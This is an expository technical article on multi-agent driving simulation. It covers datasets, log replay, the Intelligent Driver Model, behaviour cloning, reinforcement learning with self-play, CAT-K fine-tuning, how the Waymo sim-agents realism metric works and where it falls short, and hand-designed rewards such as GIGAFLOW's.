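# Reinforcement learning for multi-agent driving simulation: reward design, reactivity and the gap between simulated and logged behaviour

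## What is simulated traffic, and why should it react?

Driving simulation uses computer models of roads and road users to develop and test automated vehicles. It costs far less than driving on real streets, endangers nobody, and lets engineers repeat a dangerous moment as often as they like. The car under test is called the ego, and its planner is the part of the driving system that decides how it moves. The other cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the virtual scene are called sim agents. A recording, a short formula or a neural network may control them. Researchers train such networks on recorded human driving, with reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical score), or with both.

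Much of this work leaves out cameras and other sensors. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (WOSAC; Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) set up the main public benchmark of sim agents for the robotaxi company Waymo. It represents each road user as a box with a position and a heading that moves across a map.

### What the recordings hold

A log records how the road users in a real scene moved. A car with cameras and laser scanners gathers the raw data, and software turns it into tracks that give each object's position, heading, size and speed. Because the software runs after the drive, it can use later frames to correct earlier ones. The tracks are still estimates, with gaps where a lorry hid a cyclist or a car drove out of range.

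Most of the scenes used in this field come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), introduced in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021). It contains more than 100,000 scenes from six US cities, each 20 seconds long and sampled ten times a second, for a total of over 570 hours. The maps mark lane centres, road edges, crosswalks, stop signs and the state of traffic lights. The team chose the scenes by searching a far larger collection for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, hard accelerations and close encounters. An agent that matches WOMD therefore matches a selection with more interaction than ordinary driving, in which cars mostly go straight at constant speed.

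For simulation, researchers cut these scenes into overlapping windows. Each window starts with eleven samples that give an agent one second of history up to the present moment. The next eighty samples cover the eight seconds it has to simulate. Montali and colleagues count 486,995 windows for training and 44,920 for testing, with up to 128 road users to simulate in each.

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents the second relevant dataset, nuPlan, which was built for testing planners. It contains 1,282 hours of driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Human drivers controlled the recording cars throughout, whereas most such datasets mix manual and automated driving. nuPlan also includes a simulator and a scoring system, and can run the same planner against traffic that reacts and traffic that does not.

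### How a simulator steps forward

A simulation starts from a recorded moment and advances in steps, usually of a tenth of a second. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical step. Each agent receives an observation of the nearby road users and pieces of road. A policy maps this observation to a probability distribution over actions and samples one, which for a car is an acceleration and a steering angle. A simple model of vehicle motion then computes the car's new position. The new positions become part of the next observation, and the cycle repeats. One complete continuation of the scene is called a rollout. Because actions are sampled at random, the same start can yield many different rollouts.

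This arrangement is a closed loop because every action changes what the agents observe next. A model that takes in one second of history and outputs all eighty future positions at once works in open loop, however accurate its forecast, because nothing that happens at second three can change its output for second four. WOSAC disallows such entries. It also requires the traffic model to be separable from the ego model, so that a tester can plug in any planner.

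### Log replay

The simplest way to move the other cars is to replay their recorded motion whatever the ego does. In *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation*, Ransiek, Reis and colleagues (2024) formalize this defect by writing a replayed car's action as a function of its recorded trajectory but not of its observation. The replay is a near-perfect copy of the scene as long as the ego moves as the recorded car did, but it stops making sense once the ego deviates. Researchers call this deviation pose divergence or simulation drift.

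Suppose a logged car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a follower 20 metres behind at the same speed. After two seconds, the first driver sees a light change and brakes at 3 m/s². The follower brakes at the same rate one second later, and the two cars stop 5 metres apart. In simulation, a more cautious planner controls the first car and brakes at the same rate but two seconds sooner. The replayed follower still repeats its logged motion.

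| Time (s) | Gap in the log (m) | Gap in the simulation (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 6.5 |
| 3.7 | 16.3 | 0 |

At 3.7 seconds the follower drives into the ego at a closing speed of 9 m/s. Any attentive human would have braked, so the simulator caused the crash. Scoring rules such as nuPlan's can limit the effect on the planner's score by penalising only at-fault collisions, those that a rule attributes to the ego, but the rest of the rollout is still worthless. A developer who tunes a planner on such scenes also risks teaching it not to brake early. According to Montali and colleagues, replayed agents generally make real drivers seem much more aggressive than they are, because the agents never give way.

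### The Intelligent Driver Model

The usual rule-based alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car in front, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which it is closing that gap:

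$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the speed the driver wants to travel at and $a$ is the maximum acceleration. On an empty road the last term in the brackets vanishes and the car speeds up until it reaches $v_0$. The desired gap $s^*$ is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, a margin that grows with speed and is set by the time headway $T$, and an allowance for closing in on the car ahead, which depends on a comfortable braking rate $b$. When the actual gap is smaller than $s^*$, the car brakes. Treiber and colleagues used a headway of 1.6 seconds, an acceleration of 0.73 m/s² and a comfortable deceleration of 1.67 m/s².

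With this follower in the example, the gap one second after the ego starts braking is 18.5 metres. The ego has slowed to 12 m/s, while the follower is still travelling at 15 m/s. For a standstill distance of 2 metres and a desired speed of 120 km/h, the desired gap is about 46 metres, and the formula gives a deceleration of 3.9 m/s². The follower brakes harder than the ego and stops before reaching it, so the false collision no longer occurs.

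IDM follows the car ahead well, but it has no steering term. Simulators therefore slide the car along the centre line of its lane, and it cannot change lanes unless a second model decides when. The only other traffic it takes into account is the car directly ahead. The formula does not represent a driver waiting to cross, a cyclist alongside, or who goes first where two lanes merge, so an IDM car cannot negotiate. In nuPlan, IDM controls only vehicles. Karnchanachari and colleagues replay pedestrians and cyclists from the log, arguing that these road users are often uncooperative and hard to model. Montali and colleagues judge IDM traffic too accommodating, the opposite fault from replay. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that such traffic is predictable and uniform, so a planner may look robust merely because it suits this one model.

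### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

Behaviour cloning learns the rules from data instead. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) defines it as plain supervised learning. Each training example pairs a situation with the action a human took in it, and training adjusts the policy to minimise its average error on those actions. The method needs only logs, not a written definition of good driving, and it can pick up habits that nobody thought to put in a formula, such as creeping forward at a junction.

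A cloned policy is trained only on situations that human drivers got into, but when it drives in closed loop, its own actions determine the situations it faces. It might steer slightly wide and end up half a metre nearer the kerb than people usually drive. Few logs show how to drive from there, so its next action is less reliable and may carry it further out. This mismatch between the states in training and the states in use is called covariate shift.

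Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard analysis in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a cloned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps of its own driving can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate over the 80 steps of a WOMD scene, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.8 if errors did not compound, but it can be as high as 64 in the worst case, which some problems do reach.

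Their remedy, DAgger (for dataset aggregation), lets the learner drive, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data, and repeats. With enough rounds, the guarantee becomes roughly linear in $T$ if an expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. But DAgger needs an expert who can answer these questions, and the drivers in a log can't be asked. Much of the later work on sim agents tries to find a substitute for that expert.

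### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning avoids the need for an expert by letting the policy learn from the consequences of its own actions. After each step the agent receives a reward, a number that says how good that step was: a penalty for a collision, perhaps, and a bonus for progress. Training seeks the policy with the highest expected total. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less, so the quantity to maximise is

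$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first step, $r_1$ the reward for the second and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the rollouts that the policy produces. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of a tenth of a second, a collision five seconds away counts about 60% as much as one that happens now. The discount therefore affects how far ahead the agent has an incentive to look.

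The formal setting is partial observation. The world has a true state, which includes what other drivers intend, and the policy, like a human driver, receives only a limited and sometimes noisy view of it. A sim agent that knew where every other car was heading would react in ways no human could.

Most of this work uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. It runs the current policy in simulation and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. It then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so. PPO limits how much one round of experience can change the policy, because one lucky batch of rollouts could otherwise ruin a policy that was working. Once an action's probability has moved outside a narrow band around its old value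 (commonly 20% either way), the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction.

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the agents in a scene. A scene with forty cars therefore supplies forty streams of experience, and the other traffic improves as the learner does. The agents are reactive from the start, because each has had to cope with others that act for themselves, but they may not react as humans would. Copies of one policy could settle on a convention that works among themselves and fails with any other driver. For example, they might never slow for a car that pulls out, because in training that car always stops. Distelzweig and colleagues found a form of this problem in their self-play policies, which had overfitted to their training partners and did worse among unfamiliar traffic.

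One way to keep a policy close to human habits is to penalise its distance from a model of human driving. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum p \log (p/q)$ for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same actions. It is zero when they agree and grows as $p$ puts more probability on actions that are unlikely under $q$. Suppose a model of human drivers brakes half the time and carries on the other half, while the learner brakes nine times in ten. The divergence of the learner from the human model is then about 0.37 in natural-logarithm units, but about 0.51 in the other direction, so the order matters. In training, the human model is a frozen anchor policy, and the penalty pulls the learner towards it. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL penalty towards a pretrained traffic model to keep reinforcement learning stable.

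### Tokenised models and CAT-K

The pretrained model in that case was SMART (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which predicts the next half-second of motion much as a language model predicts the next word from a fixed vocabulary. To build SMART's vocabulary, Wu, Gao and colleagues cut recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and clustered them into typical movements, or tokens, such as driving straight at a steady speed or turning slightly left while braking. The open-source version has 2,048 tokens. A transformer takes in each agent's past tokens, its neighbours and the nearby road, and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The simulator draws one token for each agent, carries out the movement, and repeats the process.

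The vocabulary lets a model represent several possible manoeuvres at once. At a junction where some drivers turn left and others go straight on, a model that outputs a single best position can average the two and head for the corner, whereas one that outputs probabilities over tokens can put weight on both choices. However, using tokens also delays reactions. All agents choose their tokens at the same moment without seeing one another's choices, so if the ego brakes just after a half-second token begins, the car behind cannot respond until the token ends.

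Although SMART resembles a language model, it learns by behaviour cloning and suffers from covariate shift. Wu and colleagues tried to counter this by adding noise to the training tokens, so that the model would see slightly displaced cars. In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) found that such noise did not help on WOSAC. They attributed this to random displacements being different from the ones the model itself produces.

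Their method, Closest Among Top-K (CAT-K), adds a second phase of training in which an already trained model drives. At each step, the procedure executes whichever of the K tokens with the highest probability under the model ends nearest to the agent's next logged position. It then searches the whole vocabulary for the token that would have brought the agent closest to the log, and trains the model to predict that token, without using a reward. The agent therefore makes errors that are typical of the model and learns to recover from them.

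K sets the balance between following the model and following the log. With K equal to one, the agent always takes the model's most likely token, so it may go straight on where the recorded car turned left, and the log can then no longer guide it. If K equals the size of the vocabulary, the agent tracks the log as closely as the tokens allow, which is ordinary cloning. On a validation sample, the cloned model scored 0.758 on the WOSAC realism meta-metric, where higher is better. Fine-tuning with K at 32 raised this to 0.762, and values of 16, 40 and 64 gave similar results. When Zhang and colleagues instead sampled at random from the model's five most likely tokens, ignoring the log, the score fell to 0.648.

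On the public leaderboard, the fine-tuned model scored 0.7702, compared with 0.7591 for the original SMART of the same size and 0.7614 for a version fourteen times larger. Part of the gain came from the team's thorough tuning of the cloned baseline, which alone raised the score to 0.7671. The remaining 0.0031 is a fairer estimate of what closed-loop fine-tuning with CAT-K added, and it still exceeds the 0.0023 gained from using the larger model.

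CAT-K still depends on the log because it always trains agents to move back toward the recorded path. Ahmadi and colleagues, criticizing rewards based on distance from the log, argue that returning to the recorded path is not always realistic. A driver who has just swerved to avoid a collision does not swerve back to where he would otherwise have been. CAT-K also keeps all the agents in a scene close to the log, so they get little practice with an ego vehicle that has left its logged path.

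### Three goals that come apart

These methods have three aims, which discussions of "realistic" traffic often conflate. The first is to match the log, either position by position or, as the realism meta-metric does, by estimating how probable the logged behaviour is under many rollouts. The second is to avoid infractions such as collisions and leaving the road. The third is for sim agents to respond to changes in the scene as a person would.

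Montali and colleagues want a planner to be safe and comfortable and to make progress, while they want simulated traffic to match the distribution of human behaviour. These aims can conflict even within one experiment. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a planner for the ego vehicle alone, in two ways. The version that always followed its own most likely move stayed closer to the log than the CAT-K version, at an average of 1.18 metres against 1.31, but it left the road in 1.4% of scenes against 0.35%. A low collision rate is also little evidence of good driving by itself, since a car that never moves will rarely hit anything.

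A simulated driver can match the log, or respond to other cars, without responding as a person would. Log replay matches the log exactly but does not respond. IDM responds at once and avoids the crash in the braking example, but real drivers are less uniform, and some would brake late while others would change lanes. Rahmani and colleagues warn that imitation-trained agents may match logged distributions and still fail to respond plausibly when something intervenes. They regard this ability to respond plausibly as the core requirement for closed-loop simulation.

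This third aim is also the hardest to check, because a log contains only one course of events. It shows what the follower did when the car ahead braked after two seconds, but not what the same driver would have done if that car had braked immediately. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as ReactSim-Bench, a benchmark that tests sim agents against an ego that leaves its recorded path.

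## How is simulated driving compared with logged driving?

A log gives one recorded path for each road user, and the simplest way to compare a rollout with it is to measure the distance between the two. If $x_t$ is an agent's logged position at step $t$ and $\hat{x}_t$ is its simulated position, the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) over $T$ steps are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{x}_T - x_T\rVert$$

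Average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are both distances in metres. A car that follows the logged path exactly but drives 1 m/s slower than the logged car falls another metre behind every second. After eight seconds its FDE is 8 metres and its ADE is about 4, although a passenger would hardly notice the difference in speed.

Many rollouts are sensible but differ from the log, so researchers often report minADE, which uses only the rollout closest to the log. WOSAC requires 32 rollouts per scene, and one close match gives a low minADE whatever happens in the other 31.

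Entries with almost the same minADE can have very different ADEs. Montali and colleagues reported that in the first WOSAC competition, in 2023, the winning entry had an ADE of 3.86 metres and a minADE of 1.67, while the best entry from another team had an ADE of 2.13 and a minADE of 1.68. The winners drew each rollout from one of three models to make the rollouts more varied, which raises their average distance from any single log. Across the entries, a lower minADE tended to go with greater realism, while ADE showed no such trend. But minADE is still an imperfect guide to realism. The entry with the lowest minADE did not have the best realism score, according to the winners' own report, *Multiverse Transformer* (2023).

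### Infraction rates

Infraction rates can be computed without a log. The most common are the collision rate, usually the share of agents that hit something during a rollout, and the off-road rate, the share that leave the drivable part of the map. Published figures should be compared with care because definitions vary. For instance, Rahmani and colleagues describe a scene collision rate that covers collisions between any pair of simulated agents but excludes the ego. Per-agent and per-scene rates can also differ widely. If each of ten agents had an independent 2% chance of colliding, about 18% of scenes would contain a collision.

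The infraction rate in the logs is not zero. *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* (Cornelisse) reports a collision in 4.2% of the logged trajectories and an off-road event in 16.3%, based on 5,000 randomly chosen WOMD training scenes. The recorded drivers almost certainly did not crash that often, but a tracked box that is slightly too wide or out of place can overlap its neighbour and register as a collision. Some of the off-road events may be genuine, since drivers turn into driveways and car parks that a map leaves out.

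### The realism meta-metric, step by step

Each scene has only one recorded future, so Montali and colleagues estimate how probable that future is under the simulator, using the 32 rollouts that entrants upload as a sample of the simulator's possible outputs. Thirty-two rollouts are far too few to estimate the probability of a whole eight-second scene, so the metric scores simple features of the scene separately.

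The current version of the metric, from 2025, has ten features in three groups. Kinematic features describe how an agent moves, interactive features describe its relation to other road users, and map features describe where it is on the road. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the weights. *Evaluating Traffic and Scenario Generation using Fidelity and Diversity Metrics* (Fauth, 2025), a master's thesis from Tübingen, gives the bins into which the metric sorts the values.

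| Group | Feature | Weight | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | Speed | 0.05 | 10, from 0 to 25 m/s |
| Kinematic | Acceleration | 0.05 | 11, from −12 to 12 m/s² |
| Kinematic | Angular speed | 0.05 | 11, from −0.628 to 0.628 rad/s |
| Kinematic | Angular acceleration | 0.05 | 11, from −3.14 to 3.14 rad/s² |
| Interactive | Collision | 0.25 | yes or no |
| Interactive | Distance to nearest road user | 0.10 | 10, from −5 to 40 m |
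| Interactive | Time to collision | 0.10 | 10, from 0 to 5 s |
| Map | Leaving the road | 0.25 | yes or no |
| Map | Distance to road edge | 0.05 | 10, from −20 to 40 m |
| Map | Running a red light | 0.05 | yes or no |

Time to collision is how long a vehicle would take to hit the one it is following if both kept their current speeds. A negative distance to another road user means their bounding boxes overlap.

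For each scored agent and each feature, the metric collects the simulated values from all 32 rollouts and all 80 steps, 2,560 in total, and counts how many fall in each bin. Dividing by the total gives the share $\hat{P}(k)$ of values in bin $k$. It then goes through the log moment by moment, finds the bin $k^*_t$ that contains the logged value at step $t$, and looks up that bin's share. The feature's score is the geometric mean of these shares:

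$$m = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\hat{P}(k^*_t)\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a log has only three moments, so that 32 rollouts give 96 simulated speeds. The logged speed falls first in a bin that holds 48 of them, then in one that holds 24, and then in one that holds 6. The score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is the cube root of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/16, or about 0.20. An ordinary average would be 0.27. The geometric mean is lower because it depends heavily on the moments at which the simulator made the logged behaviour unlikely.

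If the logged value fell in an empty bin at even one step, the whole product would be zero. Montali and colleagues prevent this by adding 0.1 to the count in every bin, which gives an empty bin a probability of about 0.00004. The penalty is still heavy, because if the logged speed falls in a bin with a quarter of the values at 79 steps and in an empty bin at the 80th, the score drops from 0.25 to about 0.22. Small differences can also matter, because neighbouring bins don't share counts. Each speed bin is 2.5 m/s wide, so 12.4 and 12.6 m/s fall in different bins, while 10.1 and 12.4 m/s fall in the same one. Cornelisse found that these bin edges cause large jumps in likelihood.

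Collisions, leaving the road and running a red light each count at most once per rollout. If the logged car never collides and the simulated car collides in two of 32 rollouts, the collision score is 30/32, or 0.94. If the logged car does collide, the score is the share of rollouts in which the simulated car also collides.

The last step multiplies each feature's score by its weight and adds the results. In the example, speed contributes 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.01, to the total. The leaderboard shows the average over all test scenes. Entrants must simulate every road user present at the start, but the metric scores only the ego and a few others that the dataset marks for prediction (up to eight, according to Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues in *Supplementary Material for RLFTSim*).

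Published descriptions differ on some details. Waymo's official rules page, *Sim Agents*, describes a separate histogram for each time step, whereas the formulas in Fauth's thesis and the RLFTSim supplement pool the time steps. Fauth's formulas also take the arithmetic mean of the agents' scores, while Ahmadi and colleagues take one geometric mean over all agents and time steps.

### Why real driving does not score 1

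Even 32 exact copies of the log would score well below 1. Ahmadi and colleagues tested this on 8,800 validation scenes with the 2025 metric and got 0.829. The score falls short because the metric pools values over time. If a car spends four seconds at about 11 m/s and four at about 14 m/s, the 32 copies put half of the speed values in one bin and half in another. Every logged moment then has a probability of one half, so the speed score is 0.5.

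For pooled histograms, the metric's upper limit follows from Gibbs' inequality, although Cornelisse considers the limit unclear. No distribution gives a set of observations a higher average log-probability than the observations' own frequencies do. Replaying the log therefore gets the highest possible score, apart from the effects of smoothing and gaps in the tracks.

A perfect simulator would score less than the 0.829 that 32 copies of the log receive. At a junction where half of all drivers turn left and half go straight on, it would send about 16 of its 32 rollouts each way. The log records only one choice, and all 32 copies repeat it, so they score higher than a simulator with the correct proportions. How much lower a perfect simulator would score depends on how much human drivers vary from the same starting point, which cannot be measured from one recorded future per scene. The gap between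 today's models and 0.829 is therefore an upper bound on the room for improvement.

The metric gives some credit for varied rollouts. Montali and colleagues tested Wayformer, a motion forecasting model, replanning ten times a second. It scored 0.338 with 32 identical rollouts and 0.421 with 32 different ones.

### What the score leaves out

Pooling the time steps discards their order. A car that waits four seconds and then drives for four has the same speed histogram as one that drives first and then waits. Montali and colleagues chose pooling so that an agent could score well without doing everything at the same moment as the recorded driver, and Ahmadi and colleagues defend the choice for the same reason. But the timing of a reaction is a large part of what makes it human. A follower that brakes a second late may be penalised for its distance to the car ahead or its time to collision, but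 the metric never compares when it brakes with when the human did.

The score also ignores severity, so a brief touch counts the same as a long series of crashes within a rollout. Cornelisse took logs without any infractions, copied each 32 times to serve as rollouts, and inserted artificial collisions. One collision in every rollout lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while collisions at every step of a single rollout barely changed it.

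Using one log to represent all valid futures causes a different kind of error. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) describe a scene in which the logged car turns into a car park while their agent continues straight along the road. The agent never crosses the kerb and has an off-road rate of zero, yet it receives a low map score. If the map does not mark the car park as drivable, the logged car counts as having left the road, and every rollout that stays on the road differs from the log on a feature that accounts for a quarter of the total. Even if the map includes the car park, the two routes lie at different distances from the road edge.

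Chang and colleagues also point out that faulty logs favour agents that repeat the faults. When sensor noise makes two recorded cars appear to collide, the log is more probable under rollouts with a collision than under rollouts without one. Cornelisse measured the effect by scoring copies of the logs from 5,000 scenes with every collision and off-road indicator set to "no". These copies represent a driver who behaves exactly like the human but never collides or leaves the road, yet they scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites the same figure to explain why it treats the WOSAC score as secondary and relies mainly on the share of valid scenes.

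This test probably overstates what a careful agent would lose. Its baseline is a perfect copy of the log, which reproduces each false collision in the right place. A real entry gets one second of history, which usually isn't enough to predict which tracks will turn out to be faulty, so it has few points to lose by avoiding false collisions. The exception is a fault already visible at the start, such as two parked cars whose boxes overlap.

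Even so, the score and the infraction rates can rank the same models differently. On the WOSAC validation set, Chang and colleagues' agents scored 0.741 against 0.766 for CAT-K, but collided and left the road less often. Similarly, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a fine-tuned SMART model scored 0.755 against 0.725 for a self-play policy, but collided more often.

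Cornelisse recommends treating safety as a separate requirement and measuring resemblance to humans on its own. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) made a similar separation in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* when they tested a planner on 150 WOMD scenes. On sixteen safety and traffic rules that do not refer to the log, the planner's average was within 0.04 percentage points of the replayed human driver's. On two rules that measure closeness to the log, its average was 10.1 points lower. Averaging all eighteen rules would have made the planner look worse at driving when it had mostly just driven differently. The safety average also hid a 2.3-point drop in compliance with speed limits.

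WOSAC's most serious omission for testing planners is that an entry can rank first without its traffic being tested with an unfamiliar planner. Entrants must simulate the ego as well as the traffic, and WOSAC scores both by the same comparison with the log. The ego and traffic models must be separable, but the entrant supplies both. Benchmarks such as ReactSim-Bench control the ego independently for this reason.

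Entrants upload only finished trajectories, so the organisers also cannot observe how the traffic model works. In 2023 they checked compliance with the rules by reading each team's report and found several entries that planned partly or wholly in open loop. One generated complete futures and drew new ones whenever it detected a collision. Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove crashes that the ego vehicle caused and make a bad planner look safe.

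### How close the top scores are

Scores can be compared only within one version of the metric. The 2023 winner originally scored 0.517. After Waymo corrected the collision and off-road calculations that December, the same entry scored 0.645, and real driving scored 0.722. The original metric gave collisions and leaving the road only twice the weight of the other features and had no red-light feature. CAT-K scored 0.770 when Zhang and colleagues published it, but 0.785 under the 2025 version.

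Cornelisse's random policy scored 0.454. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with rule-based drivers, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). Much of the range therefore lies below the score of any model that learns from data.

The best learned models have similar scores. In September 2025, Pei and colleagues compared eight leading published methods on the 2025 test set. Scores ranged from 0.7814 for a plain SMART model to 0.7858 for their own SMART-R1, a spread of 0.0044, and the best four were within 0.0014 of one another. The choice of scenes affects the score more than the choice among these models. The same plain SMART model scored 0.7725 on a 2% sample of the validation set, 0.0089 lower than on the test set.

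Because the total is a weighted sum, the 0.0044 improvement can be broken down by feature. Kinematic features contributed 0.0018, the off-road feature 0.0013, the collision feature 0.0004, and the other features the rest. So about two-fifths of the improvement came from more human-like speeds, accelerations and turning, and less than a tenth from collisions. Another model could gain 0.004 from an increase of 0.02 in every kinematic feature, with no change in safety, or from an increase of 0.016 in the collision feature alone.

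Methods with nearly equal total scores can also have different strengths. TrajTok, which came second with 0.7852, had the best map score of the eight but one of the weaker kinematic scores. Pei and colleagues attribute its weaker kinematic score to hand-written rules in its movement vocabulary, which they say make its trajectories less human-like. In *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, Cornelisse says it is hard to tell how much of an improvement 0.78 is over 0.76. That gap is more than four times the difference between the highest and lowest totals in this comparison.

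Ahmadi and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of small changes in the realism score with changes in infractions. They fine-tuned the same SMART model with different rewards, one of them derived from the realism score, and evaluated the resulting models on the same validation scenes.

| Training | Realism score | Collisions | Off-road | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% | 1.30 m |
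| Reward derived from the realism metric | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% | 1.31 m |
| Penalties for collisions and leaving the road | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% | 1.36 m |

Training on the metric raised the score by 0.0049, about 9% of the gap to the replayed log's score, and reduced collisions by roughly a fifth. The penalties reduced collisions just as much and reduced off-road driving more, but did not change the score.

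## What happens when the reward is written by hand?

The simplest reward for a driving agent pays 1 for reaching a goal and takes away 1 for a collision or for leaving the road:

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[\text{goal}] - \mathbb{1}[\text{collision}] - \mathbb{1}[\text{off-road}]$$

Each indicator equals one at the step where the event happens and zero at all others. Researchers call such a reward sparse because it is zero at almost every step.

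This reward leaves most driving behaviour unspecified. A car that brakes gently earns as much as one that brakes hard, provided both stop in time. Driving on the left earns as much as driving on the right, as long as nothing comes the other way. Where two paths cross, the cars must not collide, but their combined reward is the same whichever goes first.

Only the discount factor affects speed. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of a tenth of a second, a goal is worth 0.605 after five seconds and 0.547 after six, so a policy earns more reward by arriving sooner, even at some risk. If a collision would happen three seconds in and end the drive, arriving one second sooner raises the expected reward as long as the chance of crashing is below about 4%. A collision penalty of 10 instead of 1 lowers that threshold to about 0.7%, which is still far more risk than a human driver would take to save a second.

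### Scaling up the sparse reward

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) tested a reward of this kind in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*. In scenes from WOMD, each car's goal was the endpoint of its logged trajectory, and copies of one policy drove up to 64 cars per scene. The reward was 1 for coming within 2 metres of the goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Each car had nine seconds, the length of the recording, to reach its goal, and the simulator removed it on arrival. The policy network had only about 50,000 parameters, and its input was the current state of the scene within 50 metres of the car, with no history.

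The team trained the policy with PPO for 24 hours on one GPU, using 10,000 scenes. On 10,000 unseen scenes, 99.81% of the cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Many of those cars started right beside their goals and only had to stay there. Excluding them, 99.4% reached their goals, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road.

The policy needed varied training scenes. With 10,000 or more, it did as well on new scenes as on those it had trained on. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports that policies trained by self-play without human data caused at-fault collisions in 42.8% of tests against IDM traffic after training on ten maps, but in 5.8% after training on a thousand.

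Cornelisse and colleagues report collision and off-road rates for self-play at least fifteen times lower than those of two leading imitation models, which collided in 5–6% of cases and left the road in 6–12%. The comparison somewhat favours self-play, because the imitation models had to simulate pedestrians and cyclists, which this study excluded along with traffic lights, and their agents stayed in the scene to the end. The imitation models also learned from tracks that contain false collisions, although the researchers assumed that the logs held few or none.

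Although the failure rate per car was small, about 9% of the test scenes contained at least one failure, and the researchers estimate one crash for every 30 minutes of driving. Roundabouts, tight corners and crowded junctions caused many of the worst cases. When they moved the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, goal completion fell from 100% to 53.5%. Fifteen minutes of extra training brought it back to 100% on the same 13 scenes, which shows fast adaptation rather than a general ability to turn round.

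The researchers describe their agents as reliable but leave open whether they are human-like. None of the measures above would detect a car that reached its goal by driving on the wrong side of the road.

### GIGAFLOW's reward

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, filled many of these gaps with extra reward terms and trained on a far larger scale. GIGAFLOW, their system at Apple, uses no recordings. They stretched, sheared and mirrored eight synthetic road maps from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, into 128 variants for training. Up to 150 agents start at random places and drive to random destinations, sometimes through intermediate waypoints.

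The reward is a sum of ten terms. For most of them, each agent draws its own weight at random at the start of an episode.

| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Coming within a set radius (2 to 12 m) of a waypoint or the destination; at the destination, the car must also be slower than 3 m/s | +1 |
| Collision | Hitting another road user, with an extra 0.1 for each m/s of speed | 0 to 3 |
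| Off-road | Leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Acceleration above 3 m/s², or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) above 5 m/s³ | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | Facing against the lane, with an optional extra penalty that grows with speed | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Lane centre | Distance from a preferred line, which lies up to 0.5 m either side of the lane centre | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Forward motion | Moving along the lane at more than 2.5 m/s (a bonus) | 0.0025 |
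| Reversing | Driving backwards | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Red light | Crossing a stop line on red | 0 to 1 |
| Time | Every step on which the car is moving or accelerating | 0.000025 |

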